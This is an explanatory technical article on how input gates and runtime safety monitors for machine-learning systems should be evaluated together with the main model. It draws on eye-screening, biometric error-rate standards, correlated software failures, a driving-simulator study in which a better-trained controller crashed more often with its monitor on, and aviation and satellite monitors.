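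A strict gate and a cautious main model are partly substitutes, because both send doubtful patients to a doctor. The gate does so when the photograph is poor, and the main model does so when it detects a faint suggestion of disease. Of the 571 patients without an IDx-DR result, 130 had the disease, so referring them all would find one diseased patient for every 4.4 referrals. Lowering RetCAD's cutoff from 2 to 1.02 had the same yield, with one more diseased patient found for every 4.4 extra referrals. Lowering it again to 0.1 found only one more for every 11 extra referrals.

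The comparison favours RetCAD in two ways. Poschkamp and colleagues chose the lower cutoffs using the same patients they tested them on, so a new group of patients would probably show a worse trade-off. The referral counts also leave out RetCAD's quality warnings, which covered 120 patients. Referring all of them, as the software recommends, could raise the total at the lowest cutoff from 766 to as many as 886, close to the 900 for IDx-DR. The increase would be smaller than 120 because some of these patients were already being referred. RetCAD's maker provided the analyses free of charge, although the researchers say it had no influence on the findings.

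A lower cutoff also may not help when blur has hidden every sign of disease, because the disease score may stay near zero and the patient won't be referred even at a very low cutoff. The German data are a weak test of this, since only four patients had images with a quality score below 15. RetCAD's gate may not stop many such photographs either. In a sample of 260 eyes, those that an ophthalmologist called uninterpretable had an average quality score of 32, and the software recommends a referral for poor quality only at lower scores.

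A hospital could combine a lower cutoff for the main model with a gate that refuses only the worst photographs. To choose the two settings, it would need to vary both on the same patients and count missed cases and referrals together. Tuning only the gate would favour refusing difficult photographs, because that improves the main model's published sensitivity. Patients whose photographs the gate refuses would be left out if the hospital tuned only the main model.

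### The accounting rule in biometrics

Makers of fingerprint and face recognition systems have a standard method for this accounting. A scanner at a door first has to capture a usable print and then compare it with a stored one, so a genuine employee can be turned away at either stage. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), an international standard, sets out how to combine the two. It defines these rates for a system that allows one attempt:

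- The failure-to-acquire rate (FTAR) is the share of attempts that produce no usable sample, including those that the quality check rejects.
- The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of completed comparisons in which the system fails to recognise the right person.
- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of completed comparisons in which it accepts the wrong person.

The error rates of the whole system are then

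false reject rate = FTAR + (1 − FTAR)·FNMR

false accept rate = (1 − FTAR)·FMR

Testers must leave failed acquisitions out of the two matching rates and include them in the two system rates. They must also measure everything at the same quality threshold, so that a manufacturer can't quote its matching errors at a strict threshold and its acquisition failures at a lenient one.

Suppose a fingerprint scanner fails to acquire 3% of genuine users' prints and fails to match 2% of the rest. It turns away about 4.9% of genuine users (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.02). If the manufacturer tightens the quality check so that the scanner rejects 8% of prints and fails to match only 1% of the rest, the matching error halves, but the scanner turns away about 8.9% of genuine users (0.08 + 0.92 × 0.01). *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, guidance from 2002, warned of this trade-off and gave similar formulas.

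Calculating the false reject rate is equivalent to counting refusals as missed cases. For diseased patients in the German study, the equivalents of FTAR and FNMR are 41.5% and 9.8%. The formula gives 0.415 + 0.585 × 0.098, or about 47%, which is consistent with the 52.7% sensitivity that Poschkamp and colleagues report for all patients.

ISO/IEC also covers people who never get as far as an ordinary attempt because the system could not store a reference print for them. A "generalized" false reject rate adds this failure-to-enrol rate (FTER) as an earlier stage:

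FTER + (1 − FTER)·FTAR + (1 − FTER)(1 − FTAR)·FNMR

The 98 German patients without a photograph are a similar case in eye screening. If an evaluation doesn't account for them, a product could look better simply because the people it served worst were not counted.

For systems that allow several attempts, ISO/IEC requires testers to measure error rates on complete sequences of attempts. Multiplying single-attempt rates can give quite inaccurate results, because a person whose finger fails once is likely to fail again.

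Under the biometric rules, the effect of a refusal also depends on what the scan is for. At a locked door, a failed scan keeps the person out whether or not they are authorized, so it adds to false rejections and reduces false acceptances. Some benefit offices instead use scans to check that an applicant is not already enrolled under another name. According to *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, a failed scan there may let a false claim through if the office's policy is to accept people whom it cannot scan.

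## When both models fail on the same inputs

Suppose a gate misses 6% of the inputs it should stop, and the main model gets 6% of inputs wrong. The two models would both fail on only 0.36% of inputs if their failures were independent, but a dim photograph with a faint lesion, for example, may be hard for both. A developer can avoid the problem by measuring the main model's error rate on the inputs the gate admits, but separate tests of the two models don't provide that figure.

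Software engineers encountered the same problem when they began running two separately written programs in aircraft and railway signalling, hoping that one would work where the other failed.

### The covariance of difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs tend to fail together even if the teams that write them have no contact. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the argument with a difficulty function, θ(x). This is the chance that a program written for the task will fail on input x. If two teams work separately, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

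P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average difficulty, so the first term is the probability of joint failure if the programs failed independently. Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, and otherwise it adds to the joint failures. When one program fails, the input is probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

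Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended this to programs developed by different methods. For a gate and a main model, with a difficulty function for each, the formula is

P(both fail) = E[θ_gate] × E[θ_main] + Cov(θ_gate, θ_main)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for the gate also tend to be hard for the main model. In the table, each model fails on half of the hardest 10% of inputs and on 1% of the rest.

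| Inputs | Share of all inputs | Each model fails on | Both fail on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| Others | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| All | 100% | 5.9% | 2.5% |

If the two models failed independently, both would fail on 0.059² = 0.35% of inputs. The covariance between their failures adds 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.50 − 0.01)² = 2.16 percentage points, so both fail on 2.5% of inputs, about seven times the independent rate. When the gate fails, the main model also fails 43% of the time, compared with 5.9% across all inputs.

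If the gate's hardest 10% of inputs and the main model's hardest 10% did not overlap, the covariance would be negative and both models would fail on only 0.11% of inputs. Littlewood and Miller point out that two models can in theory fail together less often than independent models would, but Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming this in a real application.

These results are also averages over all the models a developer might have produced. A particular pair could fail on the same half of the hardest inputs, which would put joint failures at 5% or more, or on opposite halves, which would put them close to zero. The developer therefore has to count the joint failures of the actual pair. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) does this for groups of object detectors in a driving simulator. It lists each detector's errors object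 by object and finds the ones common to all, which no voting rule could correct.

A 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson shows how much combinations of programs can differ in reliability. They ran 27 separately written programs on a million test cases, and the programs failed together too often for their failures to be plausibly independent. According to Littlewood and colleagues, groups of three programs that decided by majority vote were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

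### Where shared failures come from

Models trained on the same data often make the same mistakes. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, tested this with networks that classify handwritten digits, all trained on the same 60,000 images. Some were convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns, and others were simpler, fully connected networks. Networks of the same type differed only in numerical precision. None of them was a gate, but their published results on 10,000 test images show how much two models' errors differ when their designs differ.

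| Pair | Error rates | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected | 1.60% and 1.51% | 0.02% | 1.26% |
| Fully connected and convolutional | 1.60% and 0.42% | 0.007% | 0.25% |
| Two convolutional | 0.42% and 0.49% | 0.002% | 0.24% |

Replacing one of the fully connected networks with a convolutional one seems to remove most of the joint errors, mainly because the convolutional network makes fewer errors of any kind. Of the 42 images it misread, the fully connected network also misread 25, and the second convolutional network misread 24. Using a different type of network therefore gave no extra protection against the better network's mistakes.

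Training the two models on separate data may help more, but splitting one dataset can make each model less accurate. When Doran and Reif gave each of two convolutional networks half of the images, the networks' error rates rose to 0.58% and 0.44%. Adding their outputs brought the error rate down to 0.43%, no better than one network trained on all the images. To avoid this loss, a developer would have to collect a second dataset. The models may still make the same errors if both start from the same foundation model (a large model trained for general use), which *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists as another source of correlated errors.

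Language models' errors are also correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how often models that judge other models' answers make the same errors. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A different model is better than a retrained copy, but its errors still overlap with the first model's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more correlated errors, even if they come from different companies and have different designs.

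A model's maker is a poor guide to whether its errors will overlap with another model's. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge had more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes. Replacing a single judge with a multi-stage system improved results by 10 points where their errors overlapped least and by 3 points where they overlapped most. The comparison covers only six systems and two judges, but it supports choosing a gate by measuring how much its errors overlap with the main model's.

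A gate that reads the main model's internal features is more directly affected by that model's errors. If the features of dogs and cats overlap, as in Li and colleagues' test, the main model may label a dog as a cat while the gate detects nothing unusual. A separate network avoids this failure but takes more work to train and more computation to run. It also lacks information about which familiar inputs are difficult for the main model, which proved useful in Bomatter and Gouk's EEG tests.

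Shared labelling habits are harder to remove. If the same doctors decide which photographs are readable and which show disease, they may miss a lesion hidden by slight haze and label the photograph both readable and healthy. The gate then learns to admit such photographs, and the main model learns to classify them as healthy. A second panel of doctors would take more time and might not help much, because both panels would probably find the same photographs difficult.

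Labels from another kind of examination, like the one in the IDx-DR trial, should reduce the overlap between the two models' errors, because the second examination can reveal disease that the original photograph doesn't show. Collecting these labels requires examining every patient in the training set twice, and their effect on joint failures is hard to predict without an experiment.

Preprocessing is easier to separate. If one program shrinks and compresses each photograph before both models receive it, both models lose the same details. Running the gate on the original file takes only some extra computation and lets the gate detect fine noise that shrinking would hide. However, the gate then cannot detect damage done by the shrinking.

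Another simple option is to give one model a slightly altered copy of the input. Doran and Reif rotated 11 images of the digit 8 that their network had misread, and the network recognised every one at some angle. In practice, nobody would know which angle to trust. Littlewood and colleagues cite an experiment in which conventional programs failed again on a slightly changed input between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault.

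Separate sensors cost more and can still fail in the same situations. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, describe a self-driving golf cart whose safety monitor used lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to cover the camera's blind spot. In a laboratory test, the lidar either missed an obstacle there or misjudged its distance. Earlier tests in a fully virtual environment had not revealed the problem.

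### A controller that improved and a car that did not

Shared failures can also increase after testing, because developers keep retraining the main model. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, studied this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A neural network controller drove a car through a simulated town, and a separate safety monitor could apply the emergency brake. The monitor watches for collisions and does not judge whether an input is fit for the controller, so it is not strictly a gate. But its value, like a gate's, depends on the controller's errors.

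The controller and the monitor had little in common. The controller learned to drive by trial and error, while the monitor was an ordinary program with no machine learning. The monitor also had its own lidar sensor. It compared two successive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object and braked if the remaining distance was too short.

Terrosi and colleagues saved five versions of the controller at different stages of training. Each drove the same 2,400 trips, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. A trip ended when the car crashed or reached its destination.

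They then replayed every trip with the monitor switched on. They let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash, and counted any earlier alert as a false alarm. Otherwise a false alarm could have slowed the car early and kept it from ever reaching the dangerous situation. This design also meant the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause one.

The monitor made every version safer. The table compares the second version with the fifth, which had the most training.

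| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, 2nd → 5th version | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

Without the monitor, the fifth version crashed 26% to 42% less often than the second, but with the monitor it crashed 4% to 18% more often. Someone who assumed that the monitor would prevent the same share of crashes with the fifth version as with the second would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, but the actual average was 0.174.

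This happened because the extra training mostly removed crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway. With twice the vehicles, the second version would have had 69 crashes per 100 km without the monitor, which prevented 52 and missed 17. The fifth would have had 51, of which the monitor prevented about 31 and missed about 20. The monitor therefore had about 21 fewer crashes to prevent, but missed about 3 more. The controller had learned to handle situations that were also easy for the monitor, and the remaining errors were harder for both.

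Training did not always make the car less safe. With the monitor on, the fifth version crashed less often than the first, third and fourth at every level of traffic. Even the best controller crashed about once every two to three and a half kilometres without the monitor, so the cars were far from ready for the road. At normal traffic, the difference between the second and fifth versions could be due to chance, although it was in the same direction at all four traffic levels. Terrosi and colleagues say the experiment proves that the effect can occur, but does not show whether it is common or rare.

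They also suggest studying whether training a controller on the monitor's alerts would make the problem worse. That seems likely, because the training would target the errors that the monitor already catches.

### Later evidence

No study seems to have directly replicated the driving experiment, but several are relevant to parts of it. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) retrained an aircraft controller on its known failures. The range of conditions that led to failure shrank by 20%, but the old version still did better under some conditions. If a monitor were weak under those same conditions, the update could make the aircraft less safe.

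In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) trained four networks to classify small photographs. After every ten passes through the training data, they tested three gates that use the main model's outputs. On one set of unfamiliar photographs, the gates' AUROC rose almost in line with the networks' accuracy. Better training can therefore improve this type of gate, whereas the lidar monitor stayed the same while its controller changed.

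But the improvement was unreliable. Among versions of the networks whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, the AUROC varied by as much as 10% on those photographs and 20% on pictures of house numbers. Late in training, one network's gates also became worse at detecting random noise. In its most accurate version, their AUROCs ranged from 0.06 to 0.33, so they usually rated noise as more familiar than real photographs. They did not have this problem earlier, when the network's accuracy was between 85% and 92%.

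*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives theoretical conditions under which a safety guarantee holds whichever controller is used. A verifier lists the permitted actions before the controller proposes one, and the guarantee limits the probability that the list contains any unsafe action. If it contains none, even a hostile controller cannot choose an unsafe action from it. The system also needs a safe fallback, and the controller must have no way to bypass the verifier.

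An ordinary gate offers nothing this strong, because its false admission rate is an average over many inputs. The gate in the worked example fails on 5.9% of inputs overall but on 50% of the hardest ones. If a new main model made all its errors on the hardest inputs, the gate would let half of those errors through. Wan and colleagues also prove that a verifier cannot be both reliable and useful when two situations look the same to its sensors but need different responses.

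### Re-testing after every update

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must retest the whole system whenever the machine learning component changes. This is much more work than testing the two parts separately. A gate speeds up approval of updates only if developers can rely on its old test results, and the driving experiment shows that they cannot. An engineer interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) objected to moving responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, saying "It should be the combination of the two that makes up safety."

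Replacing the main model requires less retesting for photographs than for cars. A car's next view of the road depends on its last action, so a new controller needs new simulations. Stored photographs don't change, and an unchanged gate that uses nothing from the main model will make the same decisions about them as before. The developer can run the new main model on all the stored photographs, including those the gate refused, to check how many of the model's errors the gate stops and whether the model makes new errors on photographs the gate admits. If the gate uses the main model's features, its scores will change too, so the developer must first recalibrate the gate's threshold.

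A standard OOD test cannot replace this check because, as Guérin and colleagues note, such tests depend only on the task and the training data, not on the main model. A separate gate would get the same test result before and after an update to the main model, even if the gate now missed most of that model's remaining errors.

Updating the main model can also make a gate too strict. The invented gate described earlier refused about 88 of every 1,000 inputs and prevented about 20 wrong answers. If retraining on blurred photographs cut the main model's error rate on unsuitable inputs from 40% to 10%, the same refusals would prevent only about 8 wrong answers. The gate would then refuse about 11 inputs for each wrong answer it prevented, up from 4.4, and the clinic might do better with a more lenient gate.

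As the main model improves, the developer needs more test inputs to find its remaining errors. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a system must process about 4,600 representative test inputs without a failure to show, with 99% confidence, that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs. For 1 in 10,000, it must process about 46,000. A cautious developer restarts the count after each change, because a change can introduce new faults.

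If the new tests reveal a weakness, the developer can retrain the gate as well. *EvoEye* (2026) retrains a monitor that predicts collisions, using the monitor's current performance to choose which simulated drives to collect next. The retrained monitor then needs its own joint test. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) recommends joint checks after a change to the controller, the monitor or the backup. These checks cover detection errors, response delays and whether recovery is still possible. The paper also warns that raising an alarm threshold just to reduce interventions can hide declining safety. If a clinic's gate seems too strict after an update, the clinic should therefore check which errors the gate still stops before it makes the gate more lenient.

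## Input monitors in aviation, vehicles and other industries

Engineers in aviation and the car industry usually call a gate a runtime monitor. It runs while the vehicle is operating and triggers a safe fallback, such as stopping or returning control to a person, when conditions fall outside those the system is approved for. The approved conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD). For a self-driving car, they might be certain types of road, a range of speeds and dry weather.

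Some monitors apply a simple rule to readings from a separate sensor. A mobile robot in a factory can use a laser to measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and compare it with its braking distance. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, explain why this rule is too cautious for a car. A laser can't tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, so the car would have to stop for both, even though slowing slightly is enough for the vehicle. Telling them apart takes a camera and a learned model, and the monitor then has to check whether that model can handle the current image.

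A monitor can also choose between several fallbacks. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) designed one for a network that reads road signs. They added haze and blur to photographs of German signs, at several strengths and in combination, and measured the network's accuracy on each altered set. They labelled a set safe for normal driving if accuracy was above 70%. If it was between 40% and 70%, the label called for the car to limit its top speed, which gives it more time to gather images. If it was below 40%, the car would hand over to a person or stop. They then trained the monitor, a second network, to predict the label from a photograph. Because the labels are based on the main model's own accuracy, haze that leaves that model accurate enough should not slow the car.

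### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

A monitor that stops a car at every shadow prevents accidents but makes the car useless. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures that separate these effects. Like the critique of OOD detection described earlier, which some of the same researchers wrote, the paper judges a monitor by its effect on the system.

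Let S be a score for how safe the outcome is after an input, and M a score for how well the system carries out its task. Then

safety gain = average of (S with the monitor − S without it)

residual hazard = average of (S with a perfect model − S with the monitor)

availability cost = average of (M without the monitor − M with it)

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard the main model creates on its own. In the simplest version, S is 0 if the system accepts a wrong answer and 1 otherwise, and M is 0 if it rejects a right answer and 1 otherwise. All three measures are then shares of the inputs. The table gives an invented example with 100 camera frames.

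| | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Main model right | 70 | 10 |
| Main model wrong | 8 | 12 |

The safety gain is 12/100 = 0.12, the residual hazard is 8/100 = 0.08, and the availability cost is 10/100 = 0.10. Without the monitor, the hazard would be 0.20. Coverage is 1 − 0.12 − 0.10 = 78%. The residual hazard is the same as the number of wrong answers per input used earlier.

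Random rejection also lowers that number, so it is a useful baseline. Rejecting 22 of these frames at random would catch 4.4 errors and discard 17.6 correct answers on average, for a safety gain of 0.044 and an availability cost of 0.176. The invented monitor has a much higher safety gain and a much lower availability cost.

The scores can also reflect how serious each mistake is. Failing to detect a pedestrian on the pavement is less dangerous than missing one in the road. If only 2 of the 8 accepted errors could cause an accident, and S is 0 only for those, the residual hazard is 0.02.

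### When the fallback causes trouble

Guerin and colleagues tested a pedestrian-braking system in the CARLA driving simulator. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The runs included image faults such as smoke, rain and sun flare. A monitor checked the contrast of the camera image and whether the boxes drawn around detected people were consistent from one frame to the next. If either check failed, the car stopped.

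| What the scores count | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors, frame by frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Judged frame by frame, the monitor caught three quarters of the errors and rejected few good frames. Judged by what happened to the car, it prevented half of the accidents, about 4 out of 8, and reduced availability by 80%. The difference arises because an emergency stop ended the run, so one false alarm cost all the remaining frames. Each run lasted up to 220 frames. If a monitor gave a false alarm on 1% of frames, independently, the chance of at least one in a run would be

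1 − 0.99²²⁰ = 89%

A real car could drive on after a false alarm, so the 80% is probably too pessimistic. But a figure for single frames doesn't measure how often a trip will be interrupted.

A false refusal can also be dangerous. The same paper examines a drone that has lost track of its position and must land in a city. Its main model picks possible landing areas from a photograph, and the monitor examines each one at higher resolution and rejects any that seem to contain a road or building. If none pass, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored on the candidate areas, but only about a third (0.108 of 0.320) when scored on the final choice of landing place, because rejecting a good area may leave only worse ones.

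In a car with a driver, the better fallback may be not to brake. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes the early design of SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian-braking system. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake, but if it brakes for no reason, the vehicle behind may hit the car.

SMIRK is a research demonstrator that runs in a simulator and has not driven on public roads. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) wrote a complete safety case for its machine learning component, a structured argument, with evidence, that the component is safe enough. They worked with ISO 21448, a car industry standard that was then unfinished. It covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as when a camera system works as designed but can still fail to recognise a person in unusual conditions. Part of the argument relies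 on OOD detection to catch inputs that the pedestrian detector should not judge.

The first version of SMIRK had very narrow operating conditions: a straight road, perfect weather and a single pedestrian. Its safety case still needed 34 pieces of documented evidence. Borg and colleagues found that using a simulator to make training images particularly limits the value of the negative examples, which contain no pedestrian. This matters for false braking because a real street contains many more objects that might resemble a person than a simulated one does.

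### A cloud filter in orbit

The European Space Agency's satellite Φ-sat-1 carried a gate to save bandwidth. Clouds often hide the ground in satellite images, and sending those images to Earth uses transmission time and energy. According to *TinyML Enhances CubeSat Mission Capabilities* (2026), Φ-sat-1 launched on 3 September 2020 and was the first European satellite to use AI in operation to sort its images of the Earth. *Efficient FPGA-accelerated Convolutional Neural Networks for Cloud Detection on CubeSats* (2025) calls the mission the first use of a neural network for cloud detection in orbit.

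The camera recorded each scene at many wavelengths, producing a stack of images called a data cube. Software on board corrected and aligned the images, and a network called CloudScout then gave the whole cube one of two labels. A label of 1 meant significant cloud cover, and the satellite discarded the cube without sending it to the ground (*Domain Adaptation for Satellite-Borne Hyperspectral Cloud Detection*, 2023).

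*Lightweight Cloud Masking Models for On-Board Inference in Hyperspectral Imaging* (2025) gives CloudScout's accuracy as 92%, or 80 mistakes per 1,000 cubes. Rejecting a clear cube is worse than admitting a cloudy one, because the rejected images are lost, while a cloudy cube only wastes some transmission time and can be deleted on the ground. If half of the cubes were clear and the gate made both kinds of mistake equally often, it would discard 40 of every 500 clear cubes.

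Engineers on the ground could not find these losses by inspecting the data they received. They would have to have the satellite also send a random sample of refused cubes, which would use some of the bandwidth that the gate saves. A later version of CloudScout labels parts of an image separately, so the satellite could discard the cloudy parts of a scene and keep the rest.

### Three monitors for a landing camera

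The most detailed recent test of monitors in aviation is in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, by a French team that includes researchers at the aerospace company Thales. The main model is a small version of YOLOv5, a common object detector. It draws a box around the runway in images from a camera on an approaching aircraft, so that the aircraft can calculate its position.

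The images come from LARD, a public collection of landing views made with Google Earth Studio. The team kept only the 7,868 of 12,212 training images (64%) that met its operating conditions. It split these into 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of 5 other runways for validation. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of another 79 runways and included views outside the operating conditions.

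A box counted as correct only if it matched the true one closely. The team divided the area that the two boxes share by the total area they cover together and required a result of at least 0.7. Many applications accept 0.5. By this standard, the detector made an error on 20.2% of the test images. (Its published recall implies that it missed 21.9% of the runways, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

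The system uses three monitors in a fixed order:

- **Operating conditions.** The first monitor uses the aircraft's position and angle, which satellite navigation and motion sensors could supply in flight. It rejects an image if the aircraft is outside a cone-shaped approach path. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and rolled no more than 10 degrees to either side.
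- **Unfamiliar images.** The second measures the brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and number of edges in the image. The team fitted a curve to each property's values in the training images and set limits that exclude the extremes, such as the outer 1%. An image fails if any one property is outside its limits.
- **Likely model errors.** The third runs after the detector, so it is an output check and not a gate. The team recorded values from the detector's last internal layer whenever it found a training runway correctly, grouped similar ones, and noted the range of values in each group. If a new detection falls outside all these ranges, the monitor rejects it.

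The table shows what each monitor adds. The last two columns are derived from the published figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Share of rejected images that the detector got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | – |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 21% | 22% |
| Unfamiliar images | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19% | 21% |
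| Likely errors | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 11% | 38% |
| Conditions and unfamiliar images | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 35% | 21% |
| Conditions and likely errors | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 28% | 27% |
| Unfamiliar images and likely errors | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 27% | 26% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 41% | 24% |

The first two monitors together cut the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.127, at an availability cost of 0.275. Rejecting 35% of the images at random would have done almost as well, lowering the residual hazard to about 0.132 at an availability cost of about 0.279. The detector was only slightly more reliable on images that passed both monitors, with an error rate of 19.5% compared with 20.2% on all images.

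The third monitor was much better at finding errors. Paired with the check on operating conditions, it gave the same residual hazard as the unfamiliar-image monitor but rejected far fewer good images. However, it compares the detector's internal values for each box, so it has nothing to check if the detector finds no runway.

The team concludes that the monitors complement each other, because their combined gains nearly match the sum of their separate ones. This shows that they mostly catch different errors, but so would monitors that rejected images at random. Adding the unfamiliar-image monitor to the first one meant rejecting about four more good images for each extra error caught, the same ratio as random rejection. Adding the third monitor to those two meant rejecting only 1.6 more good images per extra error caught.

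These figures do not account for the first monitor's other purpose, keeping the detector within its specified conditions. The detector worked nearly as well outside those conditions, with an error rate of 22% outside the approach path and 20% inside it. That purpose does not justify the results of the monitor for unfamiliar images on ordinary clear-weather images.

### Why the unfamiliar-image monitor rejects good frames

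Like any gate that uses no information from the main model, this monitor can't distinguish the changes the detector handles well from those it doesn't. A runway may be unusually bright, or surrounded by more buildings than the training runways, and still have a clear outline. The small number of training runways probably makes the problem worse. If the limits excluded 1% at each end of the four properties, the monitor would reject at most 8% of images like those it was fitted to. It rejected 19% of the test images, which suggests that the 22 runways did not cover the normal range of appearances, or that the fitted curves were poor.

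The team then altered the test images with fog, noise, brightness changes and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The table gives some of the results.

| Test images | Detector's error rate | Images rejected as unfamiliar (derived) | Residual hazard, unfamiliar-image monitor | Residual hazard, likely-error monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.202 | 19% | 0.161 | 0.162 |
| Fog, medium | 0.261 | 79% | 0.062 | 0.204 |
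| Noise, small | 0.319 | 99.8% | 0.000 | 0.280 |
| Noise, large | 0.816 | 100% | 0.000 | 0.769 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 0.386 | 19% | 0.327 | 0.326 |

The detector was still right on 74% of images with medium fog, but the monitor rejected about four in five of those. The monitor also rejected practically every image with even a small amount of noise, so its residual hazard was perfect only because the system had stopped giving answers. Rejecting images was the right decision for large noise, which made the detector wrong four times out of five, but for small noise the monitor threw away twice as many right answers as wrong ones.

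By contrast, medium-strength frosted blur, which makes a scene look as if it were behind frosted glass, nearly doubled the detector's error rate, but the monitor rejected no more images than it did without the blur. Evidently the blur left the four measured properties within their usual limits. The third monitor, which did best on unaltered images, did badly on most altered ones, probably because the fault that caused the detector's errors also changed the internal values that the monitor uses.

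Rejecting foggy images is easier to defend than the loss of availability suggests, because the team's full definition of the operating conditions requires clear daylight without fog or rain. The images came with no weather information, so the first monitor could check only position and angle. In fog, the unfamiliar-image monitor in effect enforced the weather requirement that the first monitor could not check. The team also argues that frequent rejections are acceptable when the faults are rare.

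Even so, they judge current availability too low for safety-critical systems. They scored each image separately, but a landing involves a sequence of images. If rejections were scattered, the aircraft could use the next frame, but fog or an unusual runway may well cause rejections throughout the approach. The pilot or another navigation system would then have to complete the landing.

### An earlier benchmark

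False alarms were already the main problem in 2021, when *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues) compared three monitors on 79 test sets. One monitor reconstructed each image and rejected those it reconstructed badly. Another recorded the usual ranges of the classifier's internal values, much like the third landing monitor. The last used an adjusted version of the classifier's confidence. The tests covered new classes, noise, severe sensor faults, changes such as snow and rotation, and images altered to deceive the classifier.

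In one test, the classifier had been trained on German road signs, and Belgian signs served as the unfamiliar images. The three monitors wrongly rejected 50%, 61% and 99% of the German signs. The first also admitted 49% of the Belgian signs, so it did no better than chance. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the monitors were no more accurate overall than random ones, and they found no statistically significant difference between the three.

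Individual results varied widely. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing, the reconstruction monitor scored 0.81 for heavy snow on German signs and −0.28 for heavy fog. Testing it only in snow would have made it look far more reliable than it was.

The monitors also made the system worse on familiar images. On the same scale, the German sign classifier scored 0.96 alone and between 0.50 and 0.64 with a monitor. The monitors were also slow, taking about 96% of the processing time for each image.

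These results gave little reason to trust such monitors in a safety-critical system, but they do not show how well current methods work. The classifier was very small, with about 100,000 parameters, and some of the cutoffs were plainly unsuitable, since a monitor that rejects 99% of familiar signs has no practical use. Conformal calibration could have held that rate near a chosen target, although the monitor would then probably have admitted more Belgian signs. The landing study's version of the internal-range monitor rejected only 11% of unaltered images and did about twice as well as random rejection, so there has been some progress.

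### What Europe's aviation regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published extensive guidance on machine learning, but much of it is still provisional. Its concept paper of March 2024 (Issue 02) covers systems that assist people or work with them, and sets out objectives for companies seeking approval. EASA describes the paper as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, but companies can use it to prepare an application until formal rules exist.

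Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) say that EASA's guidelines require a company to demonstrate complete coverage of the operational design domain, with no critical gaps. They add that this is difficult with existing methods when many conditions can vary at once.

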